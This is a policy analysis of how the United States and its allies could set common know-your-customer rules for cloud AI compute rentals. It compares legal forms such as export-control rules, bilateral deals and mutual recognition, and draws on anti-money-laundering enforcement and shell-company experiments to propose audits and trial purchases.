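Competition law in the United States and the EU can prohibit rivals from exchanging commercially sensitive information. Customer names and order sizes are sensitive because two providers that know which customers they share could agree not to compete for them. Egan and Heim recommend that US competition authorities publish guidance or that Congress pass a law protecting the exchange.

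The sharing of information about cyber threats is a helpful precedent. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission have said that a well-designed scheme for such sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress gave it an explicit antitrust exemption. The comparison is imperfect because a company can learn far more about a rival's business from a customer list than from a description of malicious software.

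Encryption only partly solves this problem. It hides the customers that two providers do not share but reveals the ones they do, which are the ones they compete for. The result of an encrypted comparison should therefore go to a regulator, which would contact the providers only when a customer's total compute exceeded the limit. Reporting to governments mostly avoids the problem, because the rivals exchange nothing with each other.

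### Distrust between governments

Heim and colleagues warn that governments would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through a system for overseeing compute, because AI models are commercially and strategically valuable. Their examples are the 2022 orders to Microsoft and China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires Chinese companies to help the intelligence services when told to. The resulting distrust could drive customers away from providers in countries with such oversight and reduce international support for the systems.

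Companies have a related worry, because even a list containing only customers and their chip counts can show who is building what. If a developer's entry rose from 2,000 chips to 20,000 in March, anyone who saw this could guess that a large training run had started, months before the developer announced a model. A foreign government might pass this information to a competitor in its own country. Several governments, including those of Japan and the United Kingdom, are also building their own compute capacity, so they are not entirely neutral.

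Heim and colleagues propose confidential computing, which prevents a provider from seeing what its customers run, so the provider has no code or models to hand over if a government demands them. This would protect the most valuable secrets, but it would not hide the number of chips.

Reporting chip counts as ranges would help. If each of Marram's providers reported "500 to 750 H100s", the total would be between 2,500 and 3,750, which is clearly over the limit. For larger customers, the ranges could be much wider, so that a developer could double its cluster without changing its entry.

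Letting technology companies run the exchange would not guarantee its neutrality. Heim and colleagues note that Microsoft proposed in 2017 that big technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take sides in cyberattacks. By 2022, Microsoft was helping to defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia. This suggests that companies may not keep a voluntary promise of neutrality during a serious conflict.

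### Which steps need new law

| Step | Is new law needed? |
|---|---|
| Making providers report large customers | Yes, in nearly every allied country. The United States might be able to use the 2021 order for foreign customers. |
| Letting a government pass the reports to other governments | Probably, in most countries, because agencies can often use confidential business information only for purposes set by law. |
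| Sending owners' names from the EU to US agencies | Not if the routine exchange leaves names out. Otherwise the EU and the United States would probably need a binding agreement. |
| Limiting US access to data held by American companies | Yes. Only an act of Congress would bind future presidents. |
| Letting rival providers match customer lists | Not necessarily. Official guidance might be enough if only a regulator sees the results, but a statute would be safer. |
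| Adding up one customer's chips across providers | Probably not in the United States, where BIS could amend its rule. Allies without an access rule would have to adopt one. |

While governments work on these laws, providers could use a standard contract that requires any customer with more than 100 H100s to declare what it and its parent group rent elsewhere, and to update the declaration when the total changes. Marram might lie, and no provider could easily check, but a false declaration would give all five providers grounds to end their contracts. A provider that received a true declaration could no longer claim that it did not know about the customer's other rentals.

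## Choosing the legal form of an agreement

Most allied governments would have to change their laws before their compute providers could apply the same checks and report large customers. They also need a way to commit to those changes, because a government that acts first has no guarantee that others will follow. The options range from an American rule applied to everyone's data centres to a formal agreement in which each country accepts the others' checks. They differ in how fast they are, whether anyone can enforce them, how much say allies have, and whether they would outlast the government that made them.

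### American rules applied through chips

The United States can act without an agreement because its foreign direct product rule lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control some goods that foreign companies make in foreign factories. The rule covers a product that results directly from certain American technology or software, or that is made in a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. Chipmakers depend on American design software and machines, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip sold outside China.

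BIS enforces the rule against companies in allied countries. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a case against the German engineering company Bosch. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and car software using equipment and microcontrollers derived from American technology. Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, so it needed American licences for these German products. In June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million.

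BIS could use the same power to spread customer identification, for example by allowing large chip shipments only to data centres that identify their own customers to a specified standard. No allied parliament would have to vote, and the rule could take effect within days.

Only BIS would enforce the resulting standard. An ally's regulators would have no duty to inspect customer files, and European providers would still lack a firm basis in EU law for collecting owners' personal data. The power also depends on America's lead in technology. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that US export controls would lose their effect abroad if that lead eroded.

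The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had more lasting results when it used its foreign direct product rule to get allies to adopt their own controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China, but Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell theirs. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, and Japan and the Netherlands had new national controls in force by September. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), BIS then claimed authority over more foreign-made machines, but exempted those from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, not including South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia.

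A similar bargain could work for compute. An ally that passed an equivalent customer rule would apply its own law, and BIS would stop applying the American rule there. But Japan and the Netherlands each had only a handful of companies to regulate, while a customer rule would affect hundreds of compute providers.

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead threatened to penalise countries that "tolerate evasion", a phrase its summary of the rule does not define. A government that wanted to avoid the penalties would therefore not know whether to pass a customer identification law, ban Chinese customers or just prosecute more smugglers. The threat may well persuade governments to act, but they are unlikely to all do the same thing unless the United States tells them what would be enough.

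### Sorting countries into tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the most ambitious attempt to organise the world's access to AI chips, divided countries into three tiers. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 close allies and partners would face no restrictions on chip purchases. Countries such as China would remain shut out, and most of the world was in the middle tier.

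A middle-tier country could import about 50,000 advanced chips under the ordinary licensing system. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not need a licence or count towards this cap. Companies that met American security standards could get more by becoming approved data-centre operators:

- An operator headquartered in a close ally could apply for "universal" status, which would let it put up to 7% of its worldwide AI capacity in a middle-tier country.
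- An operator headquartered elsewhere, outside the countries of concern, could apply for "national" status and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.

These conditions would have restricted rentals as well as shipments. CSIS expected the approval system to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of compute in approved data centres, although some might still have used smaller data centres that bought chips under the country cap.

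The most useful feature for a common standard let a middle-tier country double its cap to 100,000 chips if it aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting out the extra 50,000 chips would bring in about $1.1 billion a year. A government could weigh that revenue against the cost of passing a new law much more easily than it could weigh a vague threat.

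The tiers caused the most trouble. Only ten of the EU's twenty-seven member states were in the top one, so a company could buy chips freely for a data centre in Germany but not for one across the border in Poland. The European Commission objected publicly on the day the rule was announced, arguing that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Singapore was also in the middle tier, though it was on Heim and Egan's list of allies. The White House said it had talked to foreign allies, among others, during the ten months before the rule, but those talks evidently did not produce agreement.

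The caps would have been difficult to run too. CSIS doubted that BIS could keep an up-to-date count for every country, since the bureau relied heavily on buyers' own reports. A company that had used up its allowance might get another company to buy chips for it. Exporters would also have had a reason to apply for licences before their deals were final, to reserve part of a country's cap.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The new administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that chip controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners", as KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports. BIS promised a replacement. In July 2026, however, a senior Commerce official told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis'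 *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The November rule formally repealed what was left.

The rule disappeared within four months, too soon to show whether rewards for aligned governments would work. Its end shows how quickly a system can disappear when one administration creates it in its last week, without a statute or the agreement of the countries concerned.

### Deals with the Gulf states

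The US agreement with the United Arab Emirates is the only known one in which two governments specifically promise customer identification for AI compute. In May 2025 the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. They would work together to improve "Know-Your-Customer protocols" for its compute, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The compute would be reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

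The UAE also promised a "Regulated Technology Environment", in which approved organisations follow security protocols and undergo regular audits (Al Otaiba's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* gives the Emirati account). There were already grounds for such measures. The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised* noted that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still active in the country and investigators had traced a chip-smuggling ring to places including the UAE.

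The two governments have carried out the part of the agreement about chips. By January 2026 the United States had authorised an initial sale of 35,000 chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) compares this with the roughly 500,000 chips needed for one gigawatt of compute. At that rate, the full five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would need about 2.5 million.

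In July 2026 BIS went further and let some organisations in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names three eligible groups: Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and certain American AI companies and their subsidiaries. Other companies can ask BIS for approval, and BIS will consider their "compliance capabilities and track record".

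Neither government appears to have published a protocol for checking customers. BIS does not describe one in the July rule, which only requires that everyone who receives or uses the chips be on the approved list. It is unclear whether a company that rents chips from a cloud provider counts as a user. If it did, an approved provider could rent only to other approved organisations and would have almost no cloud business, so BIS probably did not mean this.

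Approval also does not override US controls based on who uses the chips or what they use them for. BIS later included its remote-access rule in those controls. An approved Emirati company can therefore import 5,000 H100s without a licence, but still needs a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a company with a Chinese parent.

Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template for other Gulf states and strategic partners. BIS could easily adapt it by approving only providers that follow an agreed customer standard. Close allies might like other parts of it less, such as the provision that the two Emirati AI companies lose their automatic approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies", a phrase BIS does not define. Japan would be unlikely to accept a standard that required its cloud companies to become American to keep their access to chips.

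### Promises by the EU and Malaysia

The EU's promise is much vaguer. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make chip exports easier once those requirements were in place.

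The statement is a political text, not a binding treaty, and it does not mention customers or remote access. No EU law is known to have implemented this part of it. The EU has little reason to hurry, because the main reward was easier access to chips and BIS had already stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's limits on EU member states.

Malaysia promised more in a trade agreement signed in October 2025, agreeing to align with the United States' own export controls and to make sure that Malaysian companies did not undermine them. Read literally, that would commit Malaysia to following the November 2026 remote-access rule, which did not exist when it signed. But the promise was part of a tariff deal, and it can easily fail if the deal does. Negotiators should check whether the agreement is in force before they rely on it.

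Malaysia does not appear to have turned its promise to align with American rules into a duty for compute providers. Its chip permit rule is older than the agreement and covers only shipments. Just over a year after the signing, BIS added Malaysia to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Other governments may conclude that such a promise gives them little protection from American rules.

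### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition founded in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals to chips and models. In the founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the members cite President Trump's call for alliances that promote "trusted technology".

The Pax Silica coalition grew quickly, and by June 2026 its members included the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the membership at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Canada is not a member, which is a serious gap for a customer identification standard because a restricted customer could rent compute there.

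Membership of Pax Silica is not legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* that members get access to shared investments and come under pressure to coordinate their export controls. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and afterwards joined China's rival AI framework. Reuters then obtained a draft American letter to the 35 governments that had signed a related statement on AI. The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when or in what form the State Department would send the letter.

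If the coalition cannot stop a member from joining China's framework, it cannot make members pass laws on cloud customers either, but it might still be a good place to write a standard. On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience.

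No commitment on customer checks has been reported. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The coalition's most concrete security project is for cargo. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes an American plan to spend up to $50 million on a system for verifying shipments, starting in Panama. The system might help find smuggled chips but would not affect rentals of cloud compute.

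Six of the eight allies on Heim and Egan's list signed the declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. The EU and Canada did not, so a working group on customer checks would need to invite both.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments already coordinate export controls on goods with military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was set up in 1996 and has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nearly all EU states. Members agree on a list of items by consensus, and each then controls those items under its own law. The arrangement is not a treaty, but it has outlasted many changes of government. Some non-members, such as Singapore, also base their export controls on its list.

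Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and, since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, has blocked many new controls that other members wanted. The United States leaves Russia out of the country group its own rules use for Wassenaar members, but it cannot remove Russia's vote.

Even without Russia, Wassenaar would be slow. In 2013 the members agreed to control certain hacking software. Security researchers and companies protested that the American version would also restrict legitimate work, so the United States went back to renegotiate the wording. It did not issue its final controls until 2021, eight years after the original agreement, and AI chips go through several generations in that time.

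Wassenaar also controls only items that cross borders, so its members would first have to agree to regulate cloud computing, a much bigger step than adding another product to the list.

Some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have begun to coordinate export controls without Russia. In 2024, the United States and several allies adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The EU added similar items to its control list in 2025. None of them needed a new organisation to do this, and a group of allies could agree on customer identification rules in the same way.

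### Recognising each other's rules

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own law but accepts that another country's law achieves the same purpose. Japan, for example, could treat a customer identification check done under British law as equivalent to one done under its own. This goes further than letting a Japanese provider reuse a British provider's customer file, because the governments would have decided that the two systems were equivalent.

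The United States did something similar in 2024, when it introduced export controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment and created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a table of which countries qualify for each item. Exporters can ship an item to a qualifying country without a licence, and a government that wants to be added can see which control it has to adopt.

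Recognition can take a long time when the rules are complicated. The United States and the EU announced in 2013 that they would try to rely on each other's rules for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. It took them until 2016 to agree on how to treat clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers. Customer identification is simpler, but ownership tests and privacy law could still cause long arguments.

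A government can also withdraw recognition for reasons unrelated to the other country's rules. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty, although Swiss financial rules had not worsened. A compute agreement should therefore list the grounds for withdrawal and require notice of, say, six months, so that providers do not have to recheck thousands of customers at short notice.

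Recognition lasts longer when it is based on a statute. The CLOUD Act lets the US government make agreements with countries whose laws meet certain standards. Under these agreements, each country's investigators can request data directly from the other's companies. The United Kingdom signed one in 2019, during President Trump's first term. It took effect in 2022 under President Biden and was still in force when Trump returned to office. Congress could add a similar power to make agreements to the Remote Access Security Act.

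The agreement would have to separate the rules for identifying customers from the rules on who may have access. Suppose British providers trace the owners of every customer with more than 100 H100s, but British law lets them serve companies with Chinese parents. The United States could accept the British checks as "robust due diligence" under its November rule and still require a licence for those companies. If the United Kingdom later adopted an equivalent licence rule, the United States could recognise British licences too.

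### What allies object to

Allies depend on American chips, so their consent to American rules is never entirely free. They also have reason to doubt that the rules will last. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS suspended its affiliates rule, which restricted companies half-owned by listed ones, in response to trade negotiations with China. A country that had copied the rule into its own law would have had stricter controls than the United States, and its companies would have lost Chinese business to American ones. An ally could reasonably ask the United States to promise not to trade away a common standard in its talks with Beijing.

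Singapore has a particular grievance. On 15 November 2026, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration as one of ten trusted partners, BIS released the rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips there because of the risk of diversion. American officials can cite Megaspeed and the many chips that pass through Singaporean companies, but Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed too. A licence requirement for the whole country also penalises providers there that check their customers carefully.

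Allied governments had no formal part in writing the rule. Like any company, a foreign government can comment only after the rule is in force. Consulting a few allied governments confidentially would avoid the usual objection to consultation, which is that warning people would let them evade the controls. Chinese companies did rush to rent chips before the November rule, but the objection is much weaker for identification rules, since a customer who signs a contract early can still be asked for its ownership documents later.

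The EU could resist American chip controls through its 1996 blocking statute, which lets it forbid European companies to obey specified foreign laws. It has used the statute against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It has not added the chip controls to the statute's list and seems unlikely to, because European companies need the chips. But if the United States penalised an EU member for tolerating evasion of the controls, some governments would probably ask the EU to add them.

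The objections do not show that allies would have acted without American pressure. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their chipmaking machines only after the United States did, and no ally is known to have adopted a general customer identification rule for compute on its own. Pressure seems to work best when the United States names the law it wants and offers an exemption in return.

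### Combining the forms

The table rates each form on the four tests, with its main precedent in brackets.

| Form | Speed | Binding force | Allied consent | Survival of a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rule applied through chips (November 2026 rule) | Days | Strong for companies that need more chips | Not required | The power has survived under both parties, but any single rule can go |
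| Tiers of countries (AI Diffusion Rule) | Months | Strong on paper, never enforced | Very little | Failed within four months |
| Bilateral promises (UAE, EU, Malaysia) | Months to sign, longer to carry out | Weak so far on customers | Yes, often under pressure | Depends on the rest of the deal |
| Political coalition (Pax Silica) | Months | None | Yes | Untested |
| Consensus group (Wassenaar) | Years | Each member applies the list through its own law | Yes, but Russia's is also needed | Good |
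| Mutual recognition (2024 licence exception) | Probably one to three years | Strong, through national law | Yes | Good if statutes support it |

Mutual recognition is the best basis for a lasting standard, mainly because each government would enforce a law that its own legislature had accepted, but it is too slow to use alone. The November rule already covers the most urgent cases, large rentals to Chinese companies outside the United States, and could stay in place while allies write their laws.

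The United States would then need to offer something in return for those laws. The most obvious reward is to extend American companies' existing exemption from the new country licences. Even a Singaporean provider could receive it in Singapore once the country had adopted the common standard. BIS could make this change by amending its rule, without waiting for Congress.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia have all signed the San Francisco Declaration, and they could start by drafting the standard in the declaration's technology security group, with Canada and the EU as guests. Singapore should take part from the beginning, even if its law takes longer, because a standard written without it would repeat the mistake of the Diffusion Rule.

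Without waiting for that group to meet, allies could jointly ask BIS to define "tolerate evasion" in the November rule and to exempt providers from countries with equivalent customer rules. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

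## Checking that every country enforces the rules

If Japan accepts British customer checks as equivalent to its own, a customer who gets past a careless British provider can use the same check to rent compute in Japan. Each member country therefore needs to know whether the others enforce their laws. A government may be reluctant to inspect its own providers closely, because data centres bring in investment and inspections annoy the companies that build them.

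Banking is the only field in which governments have harmonised customer identification rules almost worldwide. But when researchers tested companies, they found that a country's laws were a poor guide to what its companies did.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight drug money, has about 40 members but cannot bind them. It issues 40 recommendations, including that banks identify their customers and the owners behind them. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same recommendations.

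Members check one another through mutual evaluations, in which officials from other countries review a country's laws and enforcement. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) describes a process of questionnaires, visits and a discussion among all the members. The country then gets one of four grades on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. None of the 156 countries graded on customer checks by banks was fully compliant. On extending those checks to businesses such as casinos, lawyers and company-formation firms, 114 of the 162 countries graded were non-compliant.

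Those grades mostly measured laws. The FATF has since begun to grade effectiveness as well, and gives it more weight in its latest round of evaluations. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, report that the round began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years.

A country with enough failing grades gets some time to improve. If it does too little, the FATF puts it on one of two public lists. Countries that are working with the FATF to fix their problems go on the "grey list", and those that are not go on the "blacklist". In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries, including Panama and Pakistan, and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against blacklisted countries, but grey-listing carries no formal penalty.

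### Why listing changes laws

Julia Morse, a political scientist, studied the lists for her book *The Bankers Blacklist*. In 2009 about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism, and six years later more than 100 did. Listed countries were eight times as likely as unlisted ones to adopt such a law. After five years, nearly all the listed countries had one, compared with about a quarter of the unlisted ones.

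Morse argues that foreign banks punish listed countries. Banks must scrutinise riskier customers more closely, and the list is a convenient measure of a country's risk. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, so its bankers lobby for stricter regulation, which bankers rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates of reform.

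The comparison probably overstates the effect of the list, because listed countries started furthest behind and the FATF also monitored them more closely. The FATF also threatened to suspend Turkey's membership.

Economists disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund study of 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The study used a machine-learning method to choose which other influences on investment, such as American interest rates, to control for. It measured flows against quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would lose about $1.9 billion in a quarter.

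Lagarda and Verastegui estimated the fall at only 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. They also found that countries recovered just 40% to 70% of the loss after the FATF removed them from the list. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. Even so, a government may change its laws because its bankers expect heavy losses, whether or not those expectations are correct.

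### The shell-company experiment

A law against anonymous companies achieves little if the firms that set up companies ignore it. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers to test whether these firms followed the rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the two rounds of the experiment.

In the first round, around 2010–11, the researchers found 3,773 company-formation firms in over 170 countries and territories, mainly through Google. They sent 7,146 emails from invented consultants who wanted to set up a company, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what identity documents the firm required. They rated a firm compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no photo identification.

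| Result, as a share of emails | First round (about 2010–11) | Second round (2020–21) |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Compliant | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Partly compliant | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Non-compliant | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied were non-compliant. To get an untraceable company, a customer would have had to approach about 10 firms in the rich countries of the OECD, 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. American firms did especially badly. They answered only 660 of 2,996 emails, but 274 of those replies (42%) offered a company without requiring identification. The researchers' book, *Global Shell Games*, attributes the tax havens' good results to international pressure on them since the late 1990s. Delaware had not faced similar pressure.

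The researchers also varied the emails at random. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014) reports that firms were less likely to offer anonymous companies to customers who seemed linked to terrorism, but also less likely to ask them for proper identification, presumably because more firms refused or didn't reply. Firms also complied less when customers offered to pay extra or showed signs of possible corruption. Mentioning international law had no significant effect overall.

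Allred and colleagues compared firms' answers with their countries' FATF grades. Grades on two of the three most relevant recommendations predicted almost nothing, and the third explained less than 4% of the variation. Findley and colleagues' own index of financial laws explained about 17%. Laws seem to matter somewhat, but a government that wants to know whether providers check customers has to test the providers.

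The second round showed no sign of improvement after a decade of stricter rules, though the researchers call the comparison tentative because the pool of firms had changed. The experiment also stopped at an email exchange, so a firm might have asked for a passport later. That seems unlikely, because Sharman had earlier continued to the final step with 45 firms, and none changed its requirements.

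### What the banking rules cost

Critics argue that the banking rules catch very little criminal money. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what governments recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate: governments recover about $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion.

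Pol warns that the data are poor and the findings "cannot be definitive", and other figures support that warning. Europol estimates that governments confiscate about 2% of criminal proceeds, according to ifa's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?*, which also reports that British financial companies spent up to £38 billion on compliance in 2023. The British figure is higher than the $31–32 billion Morse gives for the United States and Canada together, so the surveys are probably counting different things.

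The money recovered is also an incomplete measure of success, because it leaves out crimes the rules deterred and investigations they helped. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, think the American system is clearly better than having no rules but "seems far from effective". Total laundering has not obviously fallen either. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, writes that illicit finance is roughly 2% to 5% of the world economy, in line with estimates made decades ago.

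Some of the harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong. A bank that finds it too expensive to check customers in a risky country can stop serving that country. Morse says that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each, and that for a time no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru.

Compute providers could do the same. A small provider that gets one enquiry a month from Malaysia may find it cheaper to refuse all Malaysian companies than to learn to read the country's ownership records. A test that penalised providers only for accepting bad customers would encourage this.

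### What carries over to compute

In some ways, compute should be easier to police than banking. The United States alone has more than 4,000 banks with many millions of customers, whereas a common compute standard would cover hundreds of providers and require full checks only on customers renting at least 100 H100s. If a full check cost $10,000, it would add less than half a percent to a $2.2 million contract. Chips are also easier to count than criminal money, because a few companies design nearly all of them and a large cluster needs a building and a lot of electricity.

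Cloud compute has no inspectors, unlike banking. Judge and Kashyap describe the effects of uneven inspection in American finance. Supervisors regularly examine banks' customer checks, but money-transfer businesses are supervised by the tax authority, which reportedly does this badly. Banks have invested more in compliance and seem to comply better. If a compute regulator inspected only the hyperscalers, Oracle would probably check its customers well, while small neoclouds and resellers would do much worse and attract customers with something to hide.

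A list like the FATF's would not work in quite the same way, because no equivalent of foreign banks would automatically avoid a listed country. Restricted customers might use the list to find countries with weak checks. The agreement would need its own penalty. The simplest is for other members to stop accepting customer files from a country that fails to enforce the rules, so that its companies would have to repeat the full check whenever they rented abroad. Those companies would then have the same reason to lobby their government as bankers in a grey-listed country.

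### Trial purchases

Members could test providers by trying to rent compute under invented identities. This would be more expensive than the shell-company experiment, because renting 200 H100s takes more than one email. The invented company would need a website, a bank account, an entry in a company register and someone who could discuss computer networking with a sales team. Governments would have to help create the identities and protect the testers from prosecution for fraud. The testers would withdraw before signing a contract.

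A basic set of invented customers might include:

- an honest start-up with complete documents and a 20% Chinese shareholder
- a company whose ownership chart leaves out a Chinese parent that appears in a public register
- a company that opens two accounts for 60 H100s each, to see whether the provider adds them up
- a company that offers to pay extra if it does not have to name its owners

A provider would fail if it offered a contract without seeing an ownership chart, accepted a chart that a public register contradicted, missed the split order, or turned away the honest start-up without looking at its documents. A provider that does not reply should not be counted as passing. When Allred and colleagues sent a harmless follow-up to firms that had not replied, fewer than 5% answered, so most of those firms had probably not been screening out a risky customer.

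Thirty attempts in a country would be enough to detect a serious problem. If one attempt in ten would succeed, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will. But this is too few to rank countries, because three successes in 30 are consistent with a true success rate from about 2% to 27%. Members would have to combine several years of results before claiming that Canada's providers were more careful than Japan's.

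### Audits of customer files

Trial purchases test how a provider treats new customers, while an audit can show how it has treated existing ones. The inspector should choose customers from the provider's billing system, since a provider that picked the files could leave out customers it had never checked. For each customer, the inspector would try to identify the ultimate parent from the documents in the file and compare the chips billed with the chips declared. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* likewise proposes reviewing records of compute use after the fact, much as tax inspectors review accounts.

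Some failures would be obvious, such as a large customer with no file, or an ownership chart dated three months after the rental began. Others would take more judgement to spot. A big provider that had refused nobody all year might have had no applicants it should have refused, or its staff might have been filling in forms without reading them. The FATF's leaders have complained about this "tick-box" approach in banks, and in 2019 its executive secretary, David Lewis, said there was "a 100% failure rate" in banks' preventive measures.

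At least one inspector on each team should come from another member country. A British inspector who found gaps in a Frankfurt provider's files would have less reason to overlook them than a German inspector would. The team would still need powers under German law to see the files.

### Comparing chip deliveries with declared customers

Audits and trial purchases can test only the providers that the authorities know about. To find the others, a government can compare the chips delivered to its country with the chips that providers account for.

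Suppose exporters report delivering 100,000 H100-equivalents to a country. Its providers declare that they rent 60,000 to large customers and 15,000 to small ones. Companies use another 10,000 themselves, and 5,000 are in storage or under repair. That leaves 10,000 that nobody has declared. They might be in transit, in a data centre whose owner never registered as a provider, or in China.

A gap would count as a failure if it exceeded an agreed margin, perhaps 5%, and the government could not explain it within a few months. The gap in Nvidia's first count of Megaspeed's chips would have far exceeded that margin, but Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them. This is why the government needs time to investigate before anyone announces a result.

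The comparison should count each chip once, under its final user. If an owner leases 5,000 chips to a neocloud, which rents them to a customer, and all three companies declare them, the country will appear to have 15,000. The duplicates could hide 10,000 missing chips. A provider could also invent customers to make its numbers add up, so the auditors should contact some of the declared customers directly.

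### Publishing the results

Each year the members should publish the number of trial purchases in each country and how many succeeded, the share of audited files that were complete, and the number of unexplained chips. The members could give providers that failed six months to improve before naming them. The delay would also make the results less useful to restricted customers looking for lax providers.

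The figures should be published automatically, so that members vote only on the penalty. Kida and Paetzold note that the FATF decides case by case whether to list a country, after debate and repeated extensions. Members of a compute agreement would also want to protect their allies, and they would find it hardest to criticise the United States, which has most of the large providers and makes the chip rules. Yet American firms were among the worst performers in the shell-company experiment.

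Publication would have failed if reports came out late, described laws without giving test results, or showed the same country failing year after year with no consequence.

### Who would do the inspecting

BIS is small for the work it already has. In 2024 it had a budget of roughly $190 million for all its controls, from chips to firearms, and about a dozen officers abroad to check on exported goods. One of those officers covered all of Southeast Asia. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS must check customers and ownership chains as well as shipments. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule leaves open how BIS will measure success.

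Allied agencies have a similar problem. Singapore Customs and its counterparts elsewhere mostly know how to check goods and shipping papers. In the EU, the work would fall to authorities in 27 countries. Financial supervisors know how to inspect customer files but not how to tell whether a cluster has 500 chips or 5,000. Egan and Heim wanted the US Commerce Department's new unit to draw on expertise from across the government. Other countries could do the same by lending staff from their financial supervisors to the agencies that enforce the rules.

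A national programme would need few staff. Suppose a country has 40 providers, each audit takes three inspectors two weeks, and each of the 30 trial purchases takes one person three weeks. That is 330 weeks of work, or seven or eight full-time staff. Two more could compare chip deliveries with declarations. At $200,000 each, including overheads, ten people would cost $2 million a year.

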